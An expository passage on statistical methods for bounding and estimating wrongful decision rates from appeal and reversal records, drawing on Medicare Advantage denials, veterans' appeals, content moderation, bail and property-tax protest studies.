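The gap persisted after the study ended. GAO reports an accuracy rate of 91.9% for decisions under the VA's newer appeals process in fiscal year 2022. From 2019 to 2022, the court remanded, at least in part, over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. By the odds formula, selection alone could reconcile these figures only if veterans were about 45 times as likely to appeal a defective decision as a sound one. Selection also could not explain why the court sent back so many decisions in which the Board's own attorneys had found nothing wrong.

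The better explanation is that the Board and the court use different standards. The Board's attorneys count only errors they consider "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief must agree on each one. Even then, the judge may leave the draft unchanged. The court often remands because the Board has not explained its findings well enough, a problem that accounts for about three-quarters of the reasons for remand in the Board's data. Ho and colleagues conclude that the program was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors.

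The court's standard is not necessarily the better one. In *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, Ridgway and Ames (2018) argue that the court's remands are themselves a poor guide to error. (David Ames once ran the Board's quality review office and is also an author of the experiment.) They report that the court remands almost 80% of cases, four-fifths of them for inadequate explanation. These remands do not correlate strongly with a different result for the veteran, and the Board grants claims at the same rate as before. Judges on the court also differ widely in how often they remand. In one case the court demanded more explanation of an issue that the veteran's lawyer had waived.

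On this evidence, many remands would be false reversals if a wrong decision means one that gave the veteran the wrong result. But the law requires the Board to explain its decisions, so a poorly explained denial can be unlawful even if the veteran would have lost anyway. The Board also decides the cases that come back, so an unchanged result could mean either that it was right the first time or that it repeated its mistake.

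The experiment shows that the same decisions can have a high reversal rate and a high accuracy rate, depending on what counts as an error. It doesn't show that reversals are unrelated to quality, because remands might have fallen if the attorneys had checked drafts for the defects that the court looks for. Medicare Advantage reversals are easier to interpret in one respect, because a plan that reverses itself approves at least some of the care or payment, whereas a remand only requires another decision.

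### Defining and measuring ε

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong, because that decision may have been right on the evidence available at the time. If ε is the share of the R reversals for which this is true, the other (1 − ε) × R reversals corrected a real error.

Agarwal and colleagues report no measurements of their own, but they propose measuring ε by re-reviewing a sample of granted appeals against the original standard, without telling the reviewers how the appeals ended.

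To check whether its first decisions were wrong, a health plan would draw a random sample of reversals and mix in denials that it upheld on appeal, so that reviewers could not assume every case had been reversed. It would remove every document that arrived after the first decision, and the reviewers would apply the coverage rules in force on the date of that decision. They would then sort the reversals by cause.

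| What led to the reversal | Category | Does it count toward ε? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan overlooked a record in its own file | System error | No |
| The plan applied a limit that Medicare's rules exclude | System error | No |
| The doctor left out a required record | Input error | Yes |
| The plan never said which required record was missing | Input error | Yes, unless the standard also covers how the plan gathers evidence |
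| The patient's condition changed | No error | Yes |
| The plan conceded a sound denial to save money | No error | Yes |

Some cases are hard to classify. HHS OIG describes a plan that refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an X-ray. Medicare's rule on CT scans states that there is no general requirement to try other tests first. But CMS officials told the auditors that plans could add evidence-based criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules, and the auditors could not tell whether CMS would have accepted the X-ray requirement. Reviewers would need to settle such questions before they opened the files, or ε would depend on who read each case.

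Suppose they examine 400 reversals and find 240 system errors, 100 input errors and 60 cases with no error. Then ε is 160/400, or 40%, give or take about five percentage points of sampling error. If the plan was responsible for 40 of the input errors, ε falls to 30% under a standard that includes gathering evidence. Publishing both figures would show readers how much ε depends on the paperwork dispute.

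The categories also help a plan decide what to fix. One insurer's software matched a physical therapy claim to the wrong taxpayer number, which made an in-network provider appear to be out of network. The insurer told HHS OIG that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. Correcting a fault like that can prevent many other wrongful denials.

The upheld denials in the sample supply the other half of the correction. Let u be the share of upheld denials that were in fact wrong. The wrongful share of all appealed denials is then

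((1 − ε) × R + u × (A − R)) / A

In KFF's figures, 115 of every 1,000 denials were appealed and 93 of those were overturned, a rate of 81%. If 30% of the overturned denials were not wrongful and 20% of the upheld ones were, only about 60% of the appealed denials were wrongful. If those shares were 5% and 50%, about 86% were wrongful. The overturn rate can therefore overstate or understate the share of wrongful denials, even among the cases that people appealed. Errors in counting overturned denials as wrongful matter much more here because the plans upheld only 22 of the appealed denials. Wrongful denials that were upheld would matter more for a body that upholds most of the decisions it reviews.

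Mistakes by the re-reviewers can badly distort ε when its true value is small. If they misjudge 10% of cases in each direction and the true ε is 5%, they will report about 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Having two reviewers read each file independently would give some idea of how unreliable their judgments are, but it would not reveal mistakes they share. Reviewers trained by the plan might accept its mistaken criteria and approve the original denials, which would make ε too large, so outside reviewers would be a better choice.

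An average can also hide large differences between services, as Agarwal and colleagues warn. If two-thirds of a plan's reversals concern scans, with an ε of 5%, and one-third concern nursing stays, with an ε of 50%, the overall ε is 20%. Applying 20% to both services would understate the number of real errors in decisions about scans and overstate the number in decisions about nursing stays.

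## What can be concluded without knowing why people appeal?

An analyst who doesn't know how appealed denials differ from the rest can still rule out some values of the wrongful denial rate. In the example of 1,000 denials based on KFF's figures for 2024, plans reversed 93 on appeal and upheld 22, and nobody appealed the other 885. If the reviewers made no mistakes, W must be between 93 (if all 885 unappealed denials were right) and 978 (if they were all wrong), whatever led people to appeal.

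In symbols,

R ≤ W ≤ D − (A − R)

where A − R is the number of upheld denials. Dividing by D puts the wrongful denial rate between 9.3% and 97.8%. In the odds formula, the lower limit is the case in which every wrongly denied person appeals, which makes k about 41. The upper limit is the case in which every rightly denied person appeals, which makes k about 0.1.

### Manski's treatment of missing data

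These limits are a simple case of partial identification, the branch of econometrics that works out what range of answers the data and some stated assumptions allow. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method with a sample in which some outcomes are missing. For appeals, the missing outcome is whether an unappealed denial was wrongful. The overall rate is a weighted average of the appealed and unappealed groups:

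W/D = v × (A/D) + x × (1 − A/D)

Here v is the overturn rate, which equals the wrongful share of appealed denials if review is accurate, and x is the wrongful share of unappealed denials. For 2024, the wrongful share of all denials is then 0.807 × 0.115 + x × 0.885. Appeal records contain no information about x, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The lower and upper limits on the overall wrongful share are therefore 88.5 percentage points apart, which equals the share of denials that nobody appealed.

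More records of the same kind would not narrow the range between the limits, because the number of unappealed denials would grow in proportion. Apart from chance variation, 4.1 million denials give the same range as 4,100 with the same appeal and overturn rates. The range narrows only if people appeal a larger share of denials or someone learns more about the unappealed ones.

Researchers often avoid such wide ranges by assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. For appeals, that would set x equal to the overturn rate and make the wrongful denial rate 80.7%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and the evidence on who appeals does not justify an exception. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a general trade-off he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

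One objection to a range from 9% to 98% is that it is too wide to use. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case calculation for survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later wrote that the results were too large to be useful. Manski, who began the formal analysis of the problem in 1989, replies that researchers should accept a wide range if that is all the data and well-supported assumptions allow. They can then add assumptions and see what each one contributes. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, likewise recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range.

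### Limits for four sets of records

The table is based on the appeal and overturn rates that KFF and HHS OIG published. The last column also relies on the assumption that appealed denials are at least as likely to be wrong as unappealed ones.

| Records | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper limit with the added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% | 80.7% |
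| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% | 95% |

The records establish a similar minimum error rate for all three kinds of post-hospital care. This minimum is the share of all denials that were reversed, and it differs by only about four percentage points across the three. Their overturn rates, however, range from 36% to 95%, so ranking them by overturn rate would put nursing facilities far ahead of the others.

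The ranges also overlap, so the wrongful denial rate could have been the same in all three settings, at any value from 17.1% to 77.0%, or from 17.1% to 36% with the added assumption. The same wrongful denial rate could produce such different overturn rates only if who appealed differed greatly between settings, but the counts alone don't rule this out.

The lower limit depends on the reversals being genuine. With a false-reversal share of ε, it becomes

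W ≥ (1 − ε) × R

If half of all reversals were false (ε = 50%), the lower limits in the table would drop to between about 5% and 9%. Even then, plans would have wrongly denied at least 190,000 requests in 2024. The order of the settings could also change if ε differed between them. For example, plans might concede nursing facility appeals to avoid outside review. If that made ε 50% for nursing facilities, and ε was 10% for long-term care hospitals, the lower limit would be 8.6% for nursing facilities and 11.7% for long-term care hospitals.

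The upper limit assumes that upheld denials were right, but in Medicare Advantage the plan that upholds a denial is the same one that issued it. Without this assumption, every upper limit rises to 100%. The increase is less than one point for nursing facilities, because plans upheld so few appealed denials, and 23 points for long-term care hospitals. An insurer that cited the 77% figure for long-term care hospitals in its defence would be relying entirely on its own reviews of its denials.

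### If appealed denials are more often wrong

The assumption in the last column means that x is no larger than v. Replacing x with v in the weighted average gives

W/D ≤ v × (A/D) + v × (1 − A/D) = v

The wrongful denial rate can then be no higher than the overturn rate. The lower limit does not change, because every unappealed denial could still be correct under the assumption.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used the same reasoning early in the pandemic, when few people had been able to get a test. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, and 19.5% of the tests were positive. With no assumption about untested people, the upper and lower limits on the infection rate were more than 99 percentage points apart. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people. Because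 negative results were unreliable, they also assumed that 10% to 40% of the people who tested negative had been infected. Under these assumptions, at most 51.7% of tested people had been infected (19.5% + 40% × 80.5%), which was also the upper limit for the whole state. The lower limit for the state was 0.1%.

Their assumption had strong support, because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. Appeals have no comparable requirement. People tend to appeal when they are likely to win, which supports the assumption, but illness or not knowing how to appeal can stop people with strong cases from appealing.

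This doubt matters less for nursing facilities than for long-term care hospitals. For nursing facilities, the assumption excludes only values of x between 95% and 99.1%. If the assumption is false there, x is above the overturn rate, so more than 95% of the denials were wrongful. For long-term care hospitals, the assumption excludes everything from 36% to 77%, so the conclusion depends heavily on it.

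Reviewers' mistakes also change the new upper limit, because that limit is the share of appealed denials that were wrong. If 20% of the upheld denials for long-term care hospitals were wrong, the limit would be 49% (36% + 20% × 64%), not 36%. If 20% of the nursing facility reversals were mistaken, the limit there would fall from 95% to 76%, provided that the upheld denials were right.

Another option is to assume a limit on how far apart the two groups can be. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a bounded-variation assumption. Suppose the wrongful share of unappealed denials is no higher than the share among appealed ones and at most 40 points below it. For nursing facilities, x is then at least 55%, and the lower limit rises from 17.1% to 62%. For long-term care hospitals, the assumption has no effect, because 40 points below 36% is less than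 zero. The 40 here is invented, and a number that can change a result this much needs good evidence. A check of medical records could supply a real one. HHS OIG (2024) announced a review of the records for a sample of post-hospital cases, to determine how often plans denied requests that met Medicare's rules.

Comparing groups with different appeal habits can also narrow the range. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%, the only values in all three ranges. These limits come from the second and third doctors, even though the first has the narrowest range.

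Suppose that one hospital's staff appeal 60% of a plan's denials and win half of those appeals, while another hospital's staff appeal 50% and win 90%. If the reviewers make no errors, the share of denials that were wrong is between 30% and 70% at the first hospital and between 45% and 95% at the second. If that share is the same at both hospitals, it must be between 45% and 70%. The shares may differ, however, because one hospital may send sicker patients or worse paperwork. If the two ranges did not overlap, either the shares would have to differ or the reviewers must have made errors.

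### Decisions that wide limits can settle

A regulator may not need a precise wrongful denial rate. Suppose it is considering requiring a second doctor to check every nursing facility denial before the plan issues it. Suppose also that each check costs $200, the doctor catches every wrongful denial, and preventing one is worth $2,000 to the patient. At the lower limit of 17.1%, each check is worth $342 on average, which is more than it costs, and it is worth more at any higher rate. The regulator can therefore adopt the rule without knowing the exact rate, provided that fewer than about 42% of the reversals were false.

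If a check costs $500, whether the rule is worth adopting depends on the true rate. The rule loses $158 per denial if the rate is 17.1% and gains $1,482 if it is 99.1%. Manski favours the minimax-regret criterion, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. That shortfall could be as much as $158 per denial if the rule is adopted and $1,482 if it is rejected, so a regulator using this criterion would adopt it. A regulator with good reason to think the true rate is near the bottom of the range might reasonably reject it.

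### Testing a declared error target

The lower limit is most useful when an operator has promised to keep errors below a stated level. Agarwal and colleagues develop this use for online platforms that remove posts automatically. Each genuine reversal is one wrongful removal, so the number of genuine reversals (R) cannot exceed the number of wrongful removals (W). This holds regardless of who appeals, but if few people do, R may be far below W.

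In their example, a platform has promised that at least 97% of its removals will be correct, which allows an error rate of up to 3%. It removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. The reversals alone are 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target. Any wrongly removed posts that went unappealed would only raise the error rate, so this conclusion doesn't require an estimate of how many there were.

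The platform could reply that some of the reversals were false. The result holds as long as (1 − ε) × 47,000 is more than 30,000, or

ε < 1 − 30,000/47,000 ≈ 36.2%

This is the break-even value of ε. The platform would have to argue that it granted more than a third of its successful appeals wrongly or for some reason other than a mistake in the original decision. Publishing the break-even value lets readers judge that argument, and often makes it unnecessary to measure ε by re-reviewing a sample of cases.

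The check also works before all the appeals have arrived, because later ones can only add to the count of reversals. A platform that will end up with 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 after about 64% of them, and one that will end up with 150,000 passes it after 20%. Checking the count every day doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm, unlike repeated checks of a random sample, because the count has no sampling error.

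The conclusion holds only if every reversal counted belongs to the group of removals that the target covers, whenever the reversal happened. Agarwal and colleagues expect this to be the condition most likely to fail, since a platform's list of restored posts may mix successful appeals with bulk restorations after a software fault. If 20,000 of the 47,000 reversals came from such a restoration of older posts, the remaining 27,000 are 2.7% of removals and there is no breach. Double counting also inflates the total, so each removal can contribute at most one reversal, even if the log has an entry for every stage of an appeal.

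The appeal reviewer must also have used the same evidence, the same version of the policy and the same standard of proof as the first decision. ε can cover a few exceptions, but a platform can't use the check if it restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt but bases its target on a stricter standard. Finally, the platform must have set the target in advance, for this group of removals and independently of the appeal results. If 97% was a long-run average or an aspiration, the count shows that more than 3% of these removals were errors, but not that the platform broke a promise.

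The Medicare Advantage counts for 2024 don't quite meet the first condition, because they include some appeals of denials from the year before. The error is probably small, since the counts also leave out some appeals of denials from late 2024. HHS OIG's figures fit better because they cover one month's requests. Suppose insurers had promised that no more than 5% of their nursing facility denials would be wrongful. The lower limit of 17.1% would contradict that promise unless more than 71% of the reversals were false. An insurer that blamed missing paperwork would have to show that it accounted for that share of the reversals.

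The check replaces the argument over whether the people who appeal are typical. The parties may still disagree about which records belong together and what counted as new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues consider the change a gain because inspecting the records can settle these disagreements. That seems right for a regulator with access to the files, but outsiders who see only published totals often can't tell whether the conditions hold.

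### Harmful posts that a platform misses

Content moderation has a source of evidence that insurance lacks, because users can report posts that should have come down. If a platform removes a post after a report, and neither the policy nor the evidence has changed since it left the post up, it has admitted that it missed a violation. Agarwal and colleagues use these corrections to put a bound on recall, which is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the automated system removes.

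Suppose the system removes one million posts, and the platform later removes another 140,000 that users reported. If those 140,000 were all genuine misses, the system caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 rule-breaking posts, or 87.7%, even if all its own removals were correct. Misses that nobody reported would lower the figure further. The system could have met a promise to catch 95% only if fewer than about 38% of the 140,000 were genuine misses.

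Calculating this limit requires a complete count of the platform's removals. If a separate program had correctly taken down another two million posts of the same kind, the platform could have caught at most 95.5%, and there would be no breach. The ratio of confirmed misses to removals can also rise because the platform narrowed its policy and removed fewer posts, so a fall in total removals needs checking before the increase is attributed to the software.

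### Why comparing reversals with an audit doesn't work

A platform without a declared target might try to use a random audit instead. Experts would re-review a sample of removals and calculate an upper confidence limit for the number of wrongful removals, set so that the true number would exceed it in only, say, 5% of samples. The platform would raise an alarm if reversals exceeded that limit. Agarwal and colleagues first built this alarm and then showed that it can't detect poor decisions.

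Genuine reversals never outnumber wrongful removals, so the alarm can go off only if the audit's upper limit is below the true number of wrongful removals. With a valid audit, that happens at most 5% of the time, whether 1% or 20% of removals are wrong. As decisions get worse, the audit finds more errors, and its upper limit rises along with the reversals.

The figures below are invented. They assume one million removals, an audit of 2,000 of them in which the error rate happens to equal the true rate, and appeals that correct 40% of wrongful removals.

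| Removals that are wrong | Reversals | Audit's upper limit | Do reversals exceed the audit's limit? | Do reversals exceed a 3% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12,000 | about 36,000 | No | No |
| 10% | 40,000 | about 111,000 | No | Yes |
| 20% | 80,000 | about 215,000 | No | Yes |

As the platform gets worse, the number of reversals eventually exceeds the fixed target of 30,000. It never exceeds the audit's limit, even though the audit correctly measures that 20% of removals are wrong. The audit is still useful, because its result can be read directly as a measure of how accurate the removals are.

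If the alarm sounds, either the audit drew an unlucky sample or something is wrong with the measurement. The auditors may be missing errors that appeal reviewers catch, or the reversals may come from a different group of removals. Such an alarm could have drawn attention to the conflicting standards at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, but it would not have shown which standard was right.

Running the alarm on many groups of posts makes unlucky samples a bigger problem. If each audit has a 2.5% chance of setting its limit too low, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40% across 20 independent groups and 92% across 100. The comparison with a fixed target avoids this problem, as long as the platform openly assumes a value for ε rather than estimating it from a sample.

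The formal result doesn't apply if the audit's central estimate is used instead of its upper limit, but the change helps little. If appeals had corrected every wrongful removal, the estimate would be too low about half the time, which would set off the alarm even though nothing was wrong with either count. And if decisions got worse, both numbers would still rise together.

### When reversals stay below the target

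An operator may have missed its target error rate even if the share of removals reversed is below that target. If reversals are 2% of removals and the target is 3%, the true error rate could be 2% or 60%, depending on how many of the unappealed removals were wrong. Reversals may be few because appealing is difficult, many appeals are still pending, or reviewers misapply a policy in the same way as the software.

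For some groups, the check could not have found a breach however the appeals were decided. Kaiser's members and their doctors appealed 1.6% of its denials in 2024, according to KFF. If every appeal had succeeded, the lower limit on Kaiser's wrongful denial rate would have been only 1.6%, so the appeals could not have shown a breach of a 3% target, even if most of its denials were wrong. Kaiser's actual overturn rate was 51.0%, which puts the limits at 0.8% and 99.2%.

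Agarwal and colleagues want operators to report such groups as "uninformative", not as having passed. By their test, a group is uninformative if the check could not have found a breach even if every decision eligible for appeal had been reversed. This test works for a platform that lets users appeal only some kinds of removal. In Medicare Advantage, where patients can appeal nearly every denial, almost every plan, including Kaiser, would count as informative. Once the deadline for appeals has passed, the share of denials that people did appeal is a better guide. Agarwal and colleagues also ask operators to fix the threshold for "uninformative" before looking at the data, since an operator could otherwise choose one that let it report an unexamined group as having passed.

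## Can statistical methods estimate the errors nobody appealed?

Without added assumptions, the 2024 appeal records narrow the wrongful denial rate in Medicare Advantage only to between 9% and 98%. Several statistical methods would give a single estimate instead. They all use the appealed denials to estimate how many of the unappealed ones were wrong, so their accuracy depends on what they assume about how the two groups are related.

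Computer scientists call this difficulty the selective labels problem, a name Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him, so anyone testing a prediction model has outcomes only for released defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same problem at a company that was exploring software for small loans. He could check the software on applicants whom a loan officer had approved, because the company had their repayment records, but not on those the officer had refused, because they never had a loan to repay.

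With denials, the missing label is whether the denial was wrongful, and an appeal reveals it. Patients and doctors determine which denials an appeal reviewer sees, often for reasons that no insurer records, whereas a bail judge's own decision determines which outcomes the court sees. The calculations below assume that reviewers make no mistakes, to keep the selection problem separate from false reversals.

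### Reweighting the appealed cases

Reweighting requires a record of every denial, appealed or not, with facts such as the service, the cost and who submitted the request. The analyst uses these facts to estimate each denial's probability of appeal, then weights each appealed case by 1 divided by that probability. If people appeal one in 20 denials of a certain kind, each appeal stands for 20 denials. In this invented example, the only recorded fact is who submitted the request.

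| Submitted by | Denials | Appeals | Reversals | Weight of each appeal | Estimated wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 200 | 80 | 72 | 2.5 | 180 |
| Small practices | 800 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 92 | | 580 |

The overturn rate was 77%, but the reweighted estimate of the wrongful denial rate was 58%. The overturn rate was higher because two-thirds of the appeals came from hospitals, which submitted only a fifth of the denied requests.

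A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 for medical tests gives the same answer through a different calculation. If doctors biopsy most patients with a positive scan but few with a negative one, the scan will seem to catch more disease among biopsied patients than it does overall, because most of the cases it missed never had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes took the disease rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applied it to everyone with that result. For the denials above, 90% of the 200 hospital denials plus 50% of the other 800 again gives 580.

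Both calculations assume that, among denials with the same recorded facts, wrongful and rightful ones are equally likely to be appealed. In the odds formula, this means k must equal 1 within each row of the table. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) states the equivalent condition for auditors who want to reuse cases already checked. Auditors can ensure that the condition holds when they draw their own sample, but with an inherited sample they depend on the records including the right background facts.

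Appeal records probably don't include them. Suppose the small practices privately encouraged the patients with the best cases to appeal, and only 80 of their 800 denials were wrongful. If patients appealed 20 of those and 20 of the 720 rightful denials, the table would be the same, but the true number of wrongful denials would be 260 instead of 580. An insurer could add ten more years of records without discovering the mistake.

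*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for companies that use a language model to grade customer service. If people check only the grades that look doubtful, the average of the checked cases can remain biased no matter how many they check. Its remedy is also a form of reweighting. In a test on customer support tickets, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials while cutting the cost of human checks by 90%. It works because the company's software sets and records the probability of each check. Nobody sets the probability that a patient will appeal, so an analyst has to estimate it from whatever facts the insurer kept.

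Rare appeals also make these estimates less reliable. People appeal about 0.3% of in-network claim denials by HealthCare.gov insurers, so an average appeal would represent about 330 denials, and one extra reversal could noticeably change the estimate for a small group. If nobody ever appeals a $40 bill, there are no such cases to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail when outcomes are known only for a selected group of cases, even if the records contain every relevant fact. They can fail, for example, when some kinds of cases never enter the sample.

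Reweighting can't correct for anything the records leave out, but it is still worth doing for narrower purposes. It can show, for instance, how much of a change in an insurer's overturn rate comes from a change in the services people appealed.

### Heckman's two-equation model

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s that allows for unrecorded facts. One of its early uses was to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to denials, the first equation describes who appeals. Somebody appeals a denial if

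Zγ + η > 0

The second describes the strength of the case, S, which the analyst can observe only for appealed denials:

S = Xβ + ν

X stands for recorded facts that affect the merits, such as the diagnosis. Z includes those facts and others that affect only the decision to appeal. The analyst estimates the weights γ and β. The last terms, η and ν, stand for everything unrecorded that affects the decision to appeal and the merits, respectively. If patients can sense when they have a strong case, η and ν will tend to be high together.

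Heckman assumed that η and ν follow bell curves (normal distributions) with a correlation of ρ. The average strength of appealed cases with given recorded facts is then

Xβ + ρσ × λ(Zγ), where λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ν, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to the left of c, so Φ(Zγ) is the predicted probability of appeal. The correction term λ grows as appeals become rarer, from about 0.8 when half of denials lead to an appeal to about 1.7 when 11.5% do and 2.6 when 1.1% do.

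The analyst fits the first equation to all denials and calculates λ for each appealed one. A regression on the appealed cases, with λ as an extra variable, then gives β and ρσ. Xβ without the correction predicts the strength of every denial, appealed or not. Because a reversal is a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst would normally use a variant of this method, treating a denial as wrongful when S is above zero and fitting the two equations together.

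The model needs at least one factor in Z that affects whether people appeal but not the merits of their cases. Without one, λ depends on the same facts as Xβ, and the regression can separate them only because λ is a curve and Xβ is a straight line. When appeals are rare, λ is almost straight too, and its slope changes only from −0.90 to −0.82 between appeal rates of 1.1% and 11.5%. If stroke patients win often, it is then hard to tell from the data whether insurers wrongly deny many stroke patients or stroke patients appeal only their best cases. The estimate then depends mostly on the assumed bell curves, which nobody can check for the unappealed denials.

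Suitable factors are hard to find in insurance. Income affects who appeals, but it may also affect how well a clinic documents a case. A patient who has reached her plan's annual limit on out-of-pocket costs gains more from winning an appeal, because the plan would then pay the whole bill, but she is probably sicker than other patients.

Property taxes provide a cleaner example. In *Paying Your Fair Share*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner randomly varied what US homeowners learned about the average tax rate other households paid. Those who came to believe others paid more were less likely to appeal their own tax. Other people's tax rates have little to do with whether the county overvalued a particular house, so this information could serve as the extra factor in Z.

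### Random encouragement to appeal

Researchers can create such a factor by offering randomly chosen patients help with appeals. Suppose an adviser phones a random half of patients after a denial, explains the deadline and offers to file the form. The results per 1,000 denials might be as follows.

| Group | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 100 | 80 | 80% |
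| With help | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Difference | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Because chance decided who got the call, both groups should contain about the same share of wrongful denials. The 100 added appeals came from people who would not have appealed without help, and half of those appeals succeeded. This result is direct evidence about denials that ordinary appeal records miss, and it doesn't require assuming a bell curve.

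This estimate depends on the help changing only whether people appeal. If the adviser also writes better letters, people who would have appealed anyway may win 90 times instead of 80. Only 40 of the added appeals would then have succeeded, but the analyst would still report 50. The call must also not discourage anyone who was going to appeal, for example by making the process sound harder than they expected. The trial also has to be large. With 1,000 denials in each group, sampling error alone means the true success rate of the added appeals could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

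The trial leaves 800 denials that nobody appealed even with help. The table shows what different assumptions about them imply.

| Assumption about the other 800 denials | Wrongful among the 800 | Wrongful denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| None is wrongful | 0 | 13% |
| The winning share falls in a straight line to zero | about 20 | 15% |
| Heckman's bell curves | about 70 | 20% |
| Half are wrongful, like the added appeals | 400 | 53% |
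| All are wrongful | 800 | 93% |

If the success rate falls in a straight line, from 80% for the first hundred appeals to 50% for the second, a third hundred would win 20% of the time and almost nobody after that would win. Heckman's model fits the first two groups equally well but has a longer tail of weaker cases, which adds 50 wrongful denials to the estimate. Assuming that the rate stays at 50% gives more than three times the straight-line estimate.

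Only the lower limit of 13% is certain. The encouragement raised it from 8%, but the results still fit every row of the table. The straight line seems too optimistic, since it implies that hardly any wrongly denied patients were too ill or confused to respond to a phone call. The 53% is correct only if the winning share stops falling exactly where the trial ran out of appeals. That would be a coincidence, though very sick patients with strong cases could produce a similar pattern.

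Adding a third group that gets more help appealing would do more to settle this than running a larger trial with the same help. If the adviser filed an appeal for everyone who did not object, and 700 people appealed, researchers would have to estimate the errors in only the other 300 denials.

### Extending the results to everyone

Economists call results like these marginal treatment effects, the effects of a treatment on people who are only just willing to take it. Here the treatment is an appeal and the effect is a reversal. If all 1,000 patients stood in a line, from those who need the least encouragement to appeal to those who need the most, the marginal effect at any point would be the chance of winning for the patients there. The average along the whole line would be the wrongful denial rate. The trial measures the average for the first tenth of the line and for the second tenth.

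Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) faced a similar gap in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, which studied New York City. To measure discrimination, they needed to know what share of all defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released, but they could see this only for defendants who had been free. Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges, and a rotating calendar had assigned the cases almost at random. They compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the pattern to an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone.

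| Method | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Limits without extrapolation | 20.4–43.7% | 23.1–53.6% |

The three estimates for each group are within about four percentage points of each other because the extrapolation is short. Judges released 73% of defendants on average, and some released more than 90% after adjustment for the courtroom and time. In the appeals example, the overturn rate falls from 80% to 65% as the appeal rate rises from 10% to 20%. If that trend continued in a straight line, the overturn rate would be −55% when everyone appealed. A rate can't be negative, so the line must bend somewhere, but there are no observations beyond 20% to show where.

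The shape of the line also depends on how skilled the decision-makers are. In a simple model that Arnold and colleagues describe, a straight line is correct if strict and lenient judges are equally good, on average, at predicting misconduct. If skill changes steadily with leniency, the correct shape is quadratic. A regulator could imitate the bail design by assigning patients in rotation to advisers who differ in how readily they file appeals. This would provide many points on the line instead of two, but its shape would still depend on how well the advisers spot strong cases.

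Arnold and colleagues also tested their extrapolation on a quantity whose true average they knew. They used court records to calculate a predicted misconduct rate for every defendant, then estimated the average for all defendants from the released ones alone, and came close. An analyst of appeals could run the same test with any fact on file for all denials, such as the cost of the care. If extrapolating from appealed denials gives a poor estimate of the average cost across all denials, there is little reason to trust the method to estimate how many denials were wrong. A good estimate would be encouraging but not conclusive, since wrongfulness may follow a different pattern from cost.

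Researchers are still developing this approach. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the bail judges to make prediction algorithms account for outcomes that courts never observe, and reports that the corrected algorithms are also more accurate.

### Trials with property tax appeals

The real trials closest to the encouragement example concern property taxes. Homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, can protest the county's estimate of their home's value for free. In *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) studied 78,462 households and mailed letters to 50,394 of them, chosen at random. A basic letter explained how to protest, and a longer one added a ready-made argument based on a similar house nearby that had recently sold for less than the county's estimate.

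The basic letter raised the protest rate by 1.8 percentage points and the longer one by 3.5. These are the results for the longer letter, per 1,000 households.

| Protests | Number | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a letter | 86.7 | 67.6 | 78% |
| Added by the longer letter | 35.1 | 26.2 | 75% |

The added protests succeeded almost as often as the others, so the households that had not filed before did not have noticeably weaker cases. Inconvenience had plausibly kept them from filing. Nathan and colleagues estimate that the trouble of filing, including not knowing how, was equivalent to a cost of at least $232.

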